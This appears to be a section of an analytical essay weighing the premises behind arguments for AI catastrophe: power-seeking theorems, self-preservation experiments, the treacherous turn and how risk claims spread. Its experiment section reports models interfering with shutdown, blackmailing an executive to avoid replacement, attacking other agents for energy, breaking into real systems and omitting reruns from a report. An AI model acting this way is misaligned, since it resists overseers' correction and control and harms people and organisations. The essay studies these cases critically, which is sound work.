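*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) deals with training directly. Training shows how an agent behaves only in the training situations, and many different goals may fit that behaviour. In the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fitted the agent's behaviour equally well. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

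Now put a trained agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. The proof takes four steps:

1. Carrying on lets the agent reach n states that it can keep returning to.
2. The rewards of these states, and of shutdown, had no effect on its behaviour in training. Swapping them therefore produces another goal that fits the training equally well.
3. If a goal makes shutdown best, swapping the reward of shutdown with that of any one of the n states produces a goal that makes carrying on best, provided the agent is patient enough.
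4. Each goal that favours shutdown thus has n partners that don't, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour carrying on.

With nine such states, that is 90% of the goals.

The proof answers part of Thorstad's objection because it rearranges only the values that training left open. But it assumes that the agent learns a goal, that this goal is picked at random from those consistent with its training, and that the new situation never leads back to a state the agent met in training. Krakovna and Kramar list these assumptions and ask for work that relaxes them. The assumption about new situations is especially doubtful for language models, because their training data includes a great deal of text about machines and off switches, and developers can train them on shutdown directly.

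The disagreement is therefore about how much broad training narrows the range of goals. Thorstad expects it to do so considerably, as it does in people, and points out that many of the known failures involve very simple systems. In one, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, but it collected keys and ignored the chests. He argues that any current language model could explain why this is a mistake. A theorem that assumes goals are chosen at random can't show whether he is right.

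### Agents with unknown goals

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow assumes, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence's desires would be drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks what we could then predict about its choices. He distinguishes what would be useful for an agent to have from what it would be rational for the agent to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him, but he doesn't try to become one because it would take time and he might fail. An agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to gather resources on the way, since this would delay the milk.

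Gallow proves that random desires are equally likely to favour either act in a single choice between two. With more acts, they tend to favour those that leave less to chance. Suppose one act has a certain outcome and two others are each a coin toss between two outcomes, with all five outcomes different. If the desires follow a bell curve, the agent picks the certain act about 37% of the time, compared with 33% if there were no bias. The expected value of a coin toss is the average of its two outcomes' values, so it is less likely to be extremely high.

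Gallow also finds biases towards keeping one's present desires and towards acts that leave more choices for later. He finds none towards survival, self-improvement or resources as such, although in a particular decision staying alive may be the act that leaves more choices. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, which Helena Ward and Jen Semler co-wrote, goes further and argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

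Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more favourable to the thesis. He describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries the agent can bring about from it, where a lottery assigns a probability to each final outcome. If one position offers every lottery that another offers, plus others, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the larger set. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept some risk to get it.

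Survival fits this description fairly well. A destroyed agent can bring about only one lottery, and a surviving agent could get roughly the same one by doing nothing. Free information also fits, since an agent can always ignore what it learns. I. J. Good proved a closely related theorem about its value. Tarsney considers the case for money, energy and computing power weaker, because it assumes they help with every end.

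Tarsney and Gallow disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Tarsney's results apply when one option includes everything the other offers, and he admits that real choices rarely if ever look like that. Gallow's examples involve tradeoffs, in which milk arrives late or a would-be billionaire loses years of his life.

Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals will prefer. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. Option B lets it raise one outcome to 25% and leaves each of the others at about 8%. An agent that likes every outcome except one gets an outcome it likes 100% of the time with A and 92% with B. An agent that likes only one outcome gets it 11% of the time with A and 25% with B. Which option is more useful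 therefore depends on how many of the outcomes the agent likes.

The thesis predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because being able to bring about almost any outcome is useful for almost any goal. It may predict very little in a world of many strong competitors, where seeking power is risky and rules out other good options. The expansion premise is therefore somewhat more plausible if the fast takeoff premise is true, since a system that far surpasses all others within weeks is more likely to have a chance at near-absolute power.

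One agent's power need not come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that they would accept any topping another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents that want different things and won't give way do have to compete, but he leaves the exact conditions for competition to later work. He also doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random.

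### Survival and access in experiments

Experiments on language models can avoid the question of how to draw goals at random, because training has already given the models their tendencies. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reviews tests by Anthropic, Palisade Research and Apollo Research in which AI agents resisted deactivation, misrepresented their activities and sometimes tried to copy themselves to other machines. Chin attributes this behavior to systems pursuing goals while having tools and being aware of their situation, not to a survival instinct.

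In its best-known test, from 2025, Palisade gave models a series of simple mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it was not instructed to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when it was. Instrumental convergence would lead us to expect this interference, since a model that has been switched off can't solve the remaining problems.

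But o3 may also have prioritized the instruction to finish the problems. Researchers at Google DeepMind repeated the test with instructions that explicitly put the shutdown ahead of the task, and the resistance disappeared. Palisade later found other models that sometimes interfered with the shutdown despite an explicit instruction not to, so ambiguous instructions don't explain every case.

In Anthropic's test, also from 2025, sixteen models had access to the email of a fictional company. In one version, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs. Instructions against such behaviour made it less common but did not stop it.

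Anthropic had designed the situation to leave the models few other ways to protect themselves or their goals, so the rate is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use. The models may also have recognised that they were being tested. In one version, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. The model blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in about 7% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. If the model's statements reflected what it believed, tests that look artificial may underestimate how often models behave this way.

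*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) reports trials in a simulation modelled on Sugarscape, a classic computer world in which agents must gather food to survive. Two agents that were running out of energy could share it or attack each other for it. GPT-4o, the model that gave Thorstad an appropriate answer about cancer, attacked in 83.3% of trials and never shared. One agent said, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive," before attacking. When the instructions called the exercise a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7%.

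The published averages and spreads are consistent with six trials for each version, with five attacks under one wording and one under the other. If the wording made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 8% of the time. None of the five other models attacked under either wording, so whatever caused GPT-4o's behaviour was not common to all capable language models. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in five of six trials under the ordinary instructions and in all six under the game version.

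In another part of the study, several models became much less likely to follow instructions when completing the task meant facing a lethal obstacle. This fits poorly with Chin's explanation. A model that values survival only as a means to completing its task has no reason to abandon the task to survive, unless it might be able to finish later. The models may instead have been imitating characters who want to stay alive, since their training data contain many stories about such characters.

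The most serious evidence comes from accidents during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

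The models gained access as a means to an end, and their actions affected real organisations. But people had assigned that end, in tests of hacking ability where breaking in was part of the work. Anthropic faulted the models for failing to stop, not for seeking power beyond the task. A more capable system could still do great damage through such recklessness, without any of the long-range planning that the theorems describe.

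None of these experiments tests whether a superintelligence would acquire resources without limit, because there are only so many mathematics problems and an agent in the simulation needs only enough energy to keep going. A closer test would give a model a task it could finish with modest computing power, offer it more computing power at a small cost, and record how much it took and when it stopped. If models regularly took far more than they could use, that would be evidence from real systems for Omohundro's argument. Restraint would be weaker evidence against it, because a superintelligence might find a use for another thousand processors even if a present-day model could not.

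## Which arguments for catastrophe depend on these premises

An experiment of that kind would matter to some arguments for catastrophe much more than to others. Four arguments have shaped the debate, and their conclusions differ:

- Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the first superintelligence could probably take control of the world. The default result would be an existential catastrophe, an event that destroys most of what humanity's future could have been worth.
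- Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argued that AI systems might permanently take power from nearly all people by 2070. Joseph Carlsmith then worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research.
- Yudkowsky and Soares argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone.
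- Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that people could lose control gradually, as AI makes more and more of society's decisions.

The table shows how much of each argument is left if one of the three premises is false. A premise that isn't essential is "helpful" if the argument is weaker without it but still gives serious cause for concern, and "unnecessary" if little changes.

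| Argument | Fast takeoff | No ceiling | Expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Essential | Essential | Helpful |
| Carlsmith | Helpful | Helpful | Helpful |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Helpful | Essential | Essential |
| Gradual loss of control | Unnecessary | Helpful | Unnecessary |

Even if the expansion premise is false, a superintelligence might still seek some power, and the first three arguments all require at least that.

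### Bostrom and the discontinuity

Bostrom's argument starts from the alignment problem, the difficulty of giving an AI the goals its makers intend. Engineers eventually solve hard safety problems in many technologies, so he also needed a reason why they might fail to solve this one. *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski 2019) traces that reason to an assumption that superintelligence will probably arrive through a discontinuity, and identifies three steps in Bostrom's book that depend on it.

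One argument that depends on these premises is that a single system or project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. If many projects improve their systems gradually, the leader's rivals are nearly as capable and can together restrain it. A discontinuity, or sudden jump in capability, would instead put one project far ahead.

A fast but smooth takeoff can have the same effect. Suppose a project is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If capability doubles every year, the leader's system is about 1.2 times as capable as the rival's. If it doubles every month, the ratio is 8, and if it doubles every week, the ratio is about 8,000. Bostrom's argument therefore requires a fast takeoff, but not a discontinuous one.

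Another step is the claim that people can't solve the alignment problem by trial and error. Engineers usually learn from failures that are small enough to survive. If AI goes from harmless to dominant in one jump, there will be no intermediate systems whose failures people can learn from, and they may not recover from the first serious failure.

The third argument is the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough that people can't stop it. An AI whose goals differ from its makers' has a reason to hide this while they can still switch it off. Safe and dangerous systems would then both be expected to behave well in tests. But if AI improves gradually, systems too weak to deceive people successfully should come first, and some of them should attempt it and be caught.

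Bostrom's argument also fails if machine intelligence has a ceiling near the human level, because one system no more capable than a skilled person couldn't overpower everyone else. That ceiling would also rule out a sped-up human mind, which Bostrom counted as a superintelligence.

He relied less on the expansion premise. He argued that a superintelligence with the wrong goal would harm people because they live on resources it could use and because they might try to stop it. A machine with modest needs would still have the second reason. If it could dominate the world, it might make sure nobody ever interfered, which would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived.

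How likely a discontinuity is depends partly on what kind of technology AI is. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, a forum post, compares three cases. Guns started out worse than crossbows and improved step by step, though the steps came faster during the industrial revolution. Powered flight came abruptly, largely because few people were working on it. Nuclear weapons came abruptly because a chain reaction doesn't start until all the necessary conditions are met. Many people work on AI because it is so valuable, so a discontinuity would need a cause like the one behind nuclear weapons, such as a threshold below which a system can't usefully improve itself.

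### Garfinkel's gaps

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, became interested in AI through Bostrom's book and found its argument convincing. He later re-examined the argument, and in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) he described several gaps in it.

Garfinkel thought that Bostrom and Yudkowsky took for granted a "brain in a box" scenario, in which AI remains narrow and fairly unimportant for years and then, within a day or a month, somebody has a single system with roughly human abilities across the board. Bostrom wrote at length about what such a system would do next, but Garfinkel could not recall any discussion in the book of why progress would be so abrupt. He expected AI to take over more tasks year by year. By the time one system could do everything a person can, he thought, it would be far better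 than people at most things, and many other powerful systems would already exist. He put the chance of a very large jump below 10%.

The uneven abilities of the models of 2026 fit his picture better than the brain in a box.

Garfinkel also doubted that giving a system the right goals is a separate project from making it capable, and one that must be finished first. Suppose engineers train a cleaning robot by rewarding it for removing dust. It may tear open the sofa cushions to get at the dust inside, and nobody would buy a robot that did this. To sell one, the engineers must first find a better way to convey what good cleaning is, so a lack of alignment techniques also delays the product.

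Garfinkel himself raised an objection to this. Flaws in a city plan are harder to see than a torn cushion, so an AI city planner might be good enough for people to use but still have goals that differ from theirs in some important way.

Garfinkel's third doubt was about the step from "most possible goals would make a powerful AI dangerous" to "a powerful AI will probably be dangerous". An aeroplane with a hundred windows has about 10³⁰ possible combinations of open and closed windows, and engineers build the only one with every window closed. Thorstad makes much the same objection to the power-seeking theorems. The objection is only as strong as developers' ability to tell what goals their AI has, and goals are much harder to inspect than windows. Garfinkel expected developers to notice problems because he expected progress to be gradual, so this doubt depends partly on his first.

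His answer to the treacherous turn depends on it too. He pointed out that children lie long before they are good at it, and that a simulated robot hand had already learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it seemed to be holding the object. If a deceptive system escapes notice 90% of the time, the chance that a hundred such systems all escape notice is about one in 38,000. This assumes that the systems' chances are independent, which may not be true for copies of one model. Some small deceptions have been caught, such as the reruns that GPT-5.6 Sol left out of its write-up for Epoch AI.

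Garfinkel compared himself to someone who reads a published proof and finds a doubtful assumption and some missing steps. The theorem may be true and the proof may be repairable, but for now the theorem is unproved. His estimate of the chance of an existential accident fell roughly tenfold. He still thought people should put a lot of resources into finding out whether the danger is real.

### Carlsmith's six premises

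Carlsmith wrote his report partly in response to such criticism. He set out his argument as six premises and estimated the probability of each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

1. By 2070, people will be able to build systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or strategy, that make plans, and that understand what they could gain from power over people (65%).
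2. People will have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
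6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

The first four probabilities multiply to 13.5%. His total was about 5%, so the last two multiply to a little under 40%. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%.

Carlsmith distinguished five kinds of takeoff (fast, discontinuous, concentrated in one group, driven by AI feedback loops, and driven by one system improving itself) but assumed none of them. He noted that chimpanzees have no power over their future even though no single person rules the world, and that many AI systems could leave people in the same position without any one system being dominant. As a commenter on Adamczewski's analysis pointed out, Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage depends on the gap between the best AI and the next best, while Carlsmith's argument depends on the gap between AI and people.

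A fast takeoff would still make the fifth premise more likely, because people would have less time to notice failures and correct them. Carlsmith doubted that extra time would be enough. If developers punish a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they can detect. More capable systems will also be better at judging which attempts at gaining power would fail, so the warnings from failed attempts could stop while the danger grows. People may also see a danger clearly and do too little about it, as they have with climate change, even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896.

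The break-ins by Claude models in 2026 were the kind of warning Garfinkel expected, and they came well before any AI could take over the world. Carlsmith doubted whether developers could remove the cause of such behaviour, and not just the behaviour they catch.

The no-ceiling premise plays a smaller role in Carlsmith's argument than in Bostrom's book. Carlsmith believed that human abilities are nowhere near a hard limit, but his first premise requires only that AI beat the best humans at some important tasks. He warned readers not to take "better than human" to mean "arbitrarily capable". Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, list three ways in which AI systems could gain power: greater ability, greater numbers, and people giving them power because they are useful. The last two could be enough even if no system ever far exceeded human ability.

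Carlsmith's argument doesn't require a machine that wants the galaxy or people's atoms. But its fifth premise is about nearly everyone permanently losing power, and if AI systems were satisfied with a modest share, people might keep the rest. Carlsmith thought this might not last, because systems with long-term goals would have reason to keep adding to their power. His reply is stronger the closer the systems' desire for power is to unlimited.

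Carlsmith restated the argument in *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI (shorter version)*, written for an Oxford University Press collection. A *Summary* on the Effective Altruism Forum describes the concern as AI systems "collectively disempowering humanity", so the restated argument doesn't depend on a single dominant system either.

### Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky and Soares are far more confident than Carlsmith. Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that in April 2022 Yudkowsky announced a new strategy for MIRI called "death with dignity", ostensibly as an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that developers train AI systems without understanding them, so a superintelligence would end up with goals nobody chose, use the Earth for those goals, and defeat any people who fought it.

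The last step requires the no-ceiling premise. MIRI's essay *The Problem* defends that premise much as Bostrom did, by comparing transistors with neurons. This comparison shows how fast the parts are but not how well a machine would think.

The expansion premise is essential to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument but only helpful to Bostrom's, because they conclude that everyone dies, which is a stronger claim than loss of control. An AI that took what it needed and then stopped might leave people alive. They also argue that the AI would want to prevent people from building a rival superintelligence, but it could do that by controlling the chip factories. For everyone to die, the AI must either keep taking resources until the Earth is uninhabitable, which doesn't require going into space, or have some other reason to kill people.

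Critics have disagreed with the authors about takeoff. In *More Was Possible*, a review of the book, Collier objected that some of its premises "aren't fully explained" and described it as relying on an explosive takeoff. In a comment on a reply, *Contra Collier on IABIED*, she withdrew that description as inaccurate but maintained that the book's scenario makes sense only with "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first generally capable AI and the systems before it. A commenter on *The Problem* also thought the essay in effect relies on a very fast takeoff.

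The authors' best answer is that even a slow takeoff has a dividing line. Before it AI can't defeat humanity, and after it AI can, so developers have to test their methods before the line and rely on them after it. This is true, but how much it matters depends on how different the systems on the two sides are. If progress is smooth, the first system past the line closely resembles the last one before it, and developers can learn a good deal about the later system by testing the earlier one. A large jump would make those tests much less informative.

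The claim in their title is also conditional, because it concerns a superintelligence built with methods and understanding like today's. If a slow takeoff gave researchers thirty years to improve both, the claim could still be true, but it would no longer describe what people were about to build. The forecast that most readers take from the claim therefore depends heavily on a fast takeoff, though the conditional claim itself depends on it very little.

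### Gradual loss of control

Christiano's argument relies least on these premises. AI systems learn best when someone can measure success, and many things that people care about are hard to measure. For example, it is easier to train a system to lower the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime. In his scenario, as systems trained this way run more of the economy and government, the measured results improve while the things people wanted get worse, and eventually the systems are too complex and too useful to remove. Christiano also described a more violent version, in which systems that seek influence spread through society and then fail together.

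*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to institutions. States and companies have looked after people partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI supplies the work and the revenue, that reason disappears, even if each AI does what its owner asks.

All this could take decades, so the argument does not depend on a fast takeoff. It does not depend on the expansion premise either, because a system that lowers reported crime does not need unlimited resources. Even the influence-seeking systems in the violent version need only enough power to cause a collapse. The loss could still happen if AI never rose far above the human level, since software only as good as an office worker could replace one if it were cheaper. But people can check work of that quality. If AI became far more capable than people, they would find it harder to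 notice that the measures no longer matched what they wanted.

Hanson questioned whether more capable AI would make this worse. Economists have long studied what happens when people delegate work to agents with different interests, such as doctors who prescribe too many pills. According to Hanson, nothing in that research suggests that people do worse with cleverer agents. Christiano replied, but the exchange soon ended, and Garfinkel complained to Lempel and colleagues that a few blog posts were not enough to support such an important argument.

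It is also less clear that the outcome would be an existential catastrophe. Adamczewski noted that Christiano and Katja Grace, who had made a similar argument, seemed to take no position on this. People might correct the problem while the systems are still weak. A commenter on Adamczewski's analysis replied that a flawed system may be hard to fix but still useful enough to keep. Another imagined accidents worsening over decades, with some countries banning the research and others speeding it up in the hope that smarter systems will help, until one accident ends in catastrophe.

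### What the change of arguments means

By 2019, many people who worried about AI had moved to arguments that don't need a discontinuity. The philosopher Will MacAskill remarked that many of the most prominent were "no longer pushing the Bostrom arguments". Sceptics inferred that the old arguments were unsound, since people would otherwise have refined them instead of replacing them. They also suggested that, because people kept the conclusion after dropping these arguments, the arguments may never have been what supported it.

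Defenders answer that a new argument doesn't refute an old one. Carlsmith wrote that the basic idea had stayed the same for him: advanced artificial agents would be very powerful, and with the wrong goals they might have reason to disempower people. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* concludes that only confidence in a discontinuity has fallen. Christiano agreed with the older writers that progress would be very fast once AI reached the human level but, unlike them, he expected AI to have already changed the world by then.

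Both sides are partly right, and people's confidence is a better guide than the arguments they choose to present. Suppose someone thinks Bostrom's argument gives a 20% chance of catastrophe and an independent argument about gradual loss gives 5%. Together they give 24%. If this person then stops believing in any kind of fast takeoff, the total should fall to not much more than 5%. Garfinkel's estimate fell in roughly this way. Anyone who gave up an essential premise and remained as worried as before should explain whether the new argument is as strong as the old one or the old one never did much to persuade them.

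Some people, though, stopped presenting Bostrom's argument without rejecting its premise. A commenter on Adamczewski's analysis believed that many people who worried about a discontinuity had always thought it less than 50% likely but prepared for it because the stakes were so high. The acceleration METR measured in 2026 has also made a fast takeoff seem more plausible than it did in 2019.

Several of the most widely held concerns about AI do not depend on any of the three premises. A terrorist could use a system with the knowledge of an ordinary expert to make a pathogen, even if AI never improved further and had no goals. Governments could use existing kinds of AI to watch and control their citizens, and an arms race in AI could make war between great powers more likely. Adamczewski judged that such risks are rarely existential, and he questioned whether they are specific to AI, since other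 powerful technologies carry them too.

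## How the claims spread and what counted as evidence

In 2023 the Secretary-General of the United Nations and the president of the European Commission repeated a warning that AI could cause human extinction. Researchers had tested few of the premises behind it. The claims had taken about 25 years to spread from the forums to these leaders, mostly through people, books and grants.

### From mailing lists to legislation

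Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* traces the field of AI alignment to Yudkowsky's work at MIRI. Many prominent researchers say his writings, including a long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction, led them to join the field. Established academics then brought the subject to a wider audience. Bostrom published his paperclip paper in 2003 and *Superintelligence* in 2014, and in 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded an alignment research centre at Berkeley.

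The same year, a group of machine learning researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), that paper turned the philosophers' concerns into a technical agenda. Its five problems include unwanted side effects and "reward hacking", in which a system earns a high score without doing the job. A cleaning robot can have either problem, so engineers could work on them without believing any of the three premises. This made it easier for the field to grow, but it did not test the case for catastrophe. As late as 2020, the preface to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* said that its writers knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI at length, and that much of the thinking on that risk was still informal.

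Money came largely from donors with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources. The movement's largest funder in this area is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith used to work. Transformer, which is also funded by Coefficient Giving, reports that the funder has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of transformative AI. Applications to MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years.

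Legislators then took up the claims. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) points to a Californian bill, SB 1047, that the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco helped draft. By one description, the bill dealt with models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". The governor vetoed it in 2024. That October, the European Commission chose Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who warns of extinction, to chair one of the groups writing its code of practice for general-purpose AI.

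The effect of these contacts on policy is harder to determine. *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (Frazier, 2024) discusses a roadmap from a bipartisan group of American senators. The roadmap had a section on safeguards but made headlines for its emphasis on innovation.

### How a caveat disappeared

One line of influence can be followed from Vinge to the Secretary-General. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe most of the steps:

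1. In 1983 Vinge wrote that the singularity was coming. Nobody could yet predict the process that would bring it about, he thought, but this was "not important".
2. In 2003 Bostrom cited the 1998 discussion for a takeoff within days, but not the objections that More and others had raised there.
3. In 2009 Bostrom named two conditions for a "posthuman" future. Existing technological trends must continue, and superintelligence must be feasible. He thought both likely but guaranteed neither.
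4. In 2014 *Superintelligence* described in detail how a superintelligence might take over, and it strongly influenced elite opinion.
5. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement. It asked the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the world, signed it.
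6. Less than two weeks later, Secretary-General António Guterres told the world that scientists and experts had declared AI "an existential threat to humanity on par with the risk of nuclear war".

The 2023 statement had no references, so from then on people relied on the signatories' authority rather than on a published argument. Guterres turned the statement's comparison of priorities into a comparison of the size of the threats, and presented the signatories' opinion as that of experts in general. Fisher and Severini stress that experts disagree even about whether AI will transform society. Hinton has said that optimists and pessimists differ largely because of temperament, and that his own worry comes from being "mildly depressed".

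Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, kept closer to the statement's wording, using its phrase "risk of extinction from AI" in a September 2023 speech to the European Parliament. No one had to mislead anyone for Bostrom's two conditions and the objections of 1998 to drop out. They dropped out because each writer or speaker repeated the previous one's conclusion without the argument.

### Two studies of the field

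Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher on technology and society, began studying the people behind these ideas with four colleagues at Princeton in 2022. She said in the Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that they started with the FTX Future Fund, a charity of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, and looked at who did AI safety work. They also interviewed researchers about their daily work on alignment and how they know whether they are making progress.

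Ahmed and her colleagues concluded that several overlapping groups had become one "epistemic community", meaning people who share values and methods of producing knowledge. The abstract on a page of Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, lists four places where they observed this:

- web forums and career advice, which recruit people and give them a common reading list;
- forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive;
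- research papers;
- prize competitions.

In the interview, Ahmed said that people post research on forums without peer review, and that others build on it very quickly because they feel the matter is urgent. The community also has its own think tanks and polling organisations, whose figures, such as the share of the public that expects AI to kill everyone, then reach journalists and politicians. In her view, the community is using such institutions as they were designed to be used.

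This explains how a belief can spread quickly without much testing, but it doesn't show that the belief is false. Other young fields also have reading lists, friendly funders and students who want jobs. To show that this community is unusually prone to error, someone would have to compare it with another field of similar age, or check its forecasts. Some in the community have also invited disagreement. In 2022 the Future Fund offered prizes for arguments that would change its estimates of the risk, though the fund closed a few months later when Bankman-Fried's company went bankrupt.

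Bareis and colleagues studied the academic literature instead. On 27 September 2024 they searched the journal databases Scopus and Web of Science for papers that mentioned AI together with terms such as "existential risk" or "human extinction". They found 233 entries and kept 81 after removing duplicates and papers that only touched on the subject. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper and filled in a coding sheet on how it defined AI, how it treated time and probability, and what it said about economic and political conditions.

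Bareis and colleagues found many bold claims with little support. Many of the papers defined dangerous AI by consciousness or self-awareness without showing how a machine would acquire either. Probability estimates were very common. One paper argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, and another that a certain kind of AI system could reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 0.05%. They think such numbers have an "aura of perceived objectivity", which turns authors into experts and makes action seem necessary. Almost none of the papers discussed the chips, money and politics on which AI depends. Thorstad's paper on the singularity was one of the few that did.

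The review reports its results in words such as "many" and "a considerable proportion", so readers can't tell how common each fault is. Its search left out books, forum posts and reports from institutes, where Bostrom, Carlsmith and Forethought made their most detailed arguments. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that the databases don't cover every scientific view. They also conclude that the futures in these papers are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible dangers, but finding poor arguments in 81 papers doesn't rule out a good argument for the same claims.

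Their results also give reason to doubt that journals would have solved the problem. They chose peer-reviewed papers because they expected strict standards, but those papers had passed review with unsupported claims in them.

### The dispute over origins

Some critics object less to the arguments than to where they came from. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute that the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded, presents her paper with the philosopher Émile Torres. They argue that seven ideologies overlap so much that people should treat them as one: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Their initials spell TESCREAL. Gebru and Torres trace the bundle to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that it drives the attempt to build artificial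 general intelligence (AGI), a machine with at least human ability across a wide range of tasks.

*Whose Safety?* (2026) applies this history to AI companies' safety policies, which set out the dangers that would oblige a company to act. The paper objects that companies write these policies internally, without democratic debate, and that the policies leave out harms to Black people.

The usual reply is that a claim's origin doesn't settle whether it is true, so a eugenicist could still be right about how fast chips improve. People in the same forums also reached opposite conclusions. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and the best-known advocate of the singularity, came from the same tradition and expects people to merge happily with machines in the 2040s. If the tradition's history discredited its fears, it would discredit its hopes equally, but they can't both be false if superintelligence arrives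 and matters at all.

The ideas are also older than the movement and the Extropian mailing list. Fisher and Severini describe how, in 1904, the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated a general law of acceleration from the growth of coal production. He later predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that as machines became more capable, "the dominance of the machine" came nearer.

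Readers can still use a claim's origins to decide what to check. Adams, Vinge and Kurzweil all extrapolated from a rising curve, and Fisher and Severini think that even more careful writers such as Bostrom may have kept the assumption that history moves in a particular direction. If so, the fast takeoff premise may seem obvious to people in this tradition for reasons unrelated to AI, which makes outside measurements more valuable. The critics' point is stronger on questions of value. Whether a company's policy should cover discrimination depends on whose interests count, so it matters a great deal who took part in the discussion.

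### Forecasting records

A community that makes forecasts can be judged by them. In 2022 Garfinkel published *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, after Yudkowsky had begun to say publicly that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel worried that newcomers were adopting this estimate because of who had made it. He listed forecasts that he considered failed or overconfident:

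- In 1999 Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive suddenly, by 2010 at the latest, and to cause human extinction by default.
- In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that passed the human level between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010".
- In 2008 he thought it at least plausible that, once a small team had set off an intelligence explosion, economic output would grow by twenty factors of ten in not much more than a week, which means doubling about every two and a half hours.
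- By the early 2010s he put the chance of catastrophe at around 50%, on arguments that Garfinkel thought had important gaps.
- In the mid-2010s he relied heavily on "coherence arguments", which use theorems about rational choice to predict how advanced AI will behave. Later critics argued that the theorems imply little or nothing about this.

Garfinkel also complained that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken this record into account. But he called his own examples cherry-picked and said that a full survey would surely make the record look better. He put the chance that he would need to correct something in the post at about 50%.

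A commenter objected strongly that the two clear failures date from when Yudkowsky was about twenty, and that he tells readers on his website to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. The commenter added that the 2001 forecast was presented as "only a guess", and that the other items were still in dispute and Yudkowsky was right about them. The commenter also said that one could compile an equally embarrassing list for any prominent person in effective altruism. Another commenter answered that people can disown an opinion, but that doing so doesn't remove a failed prediction from their record.

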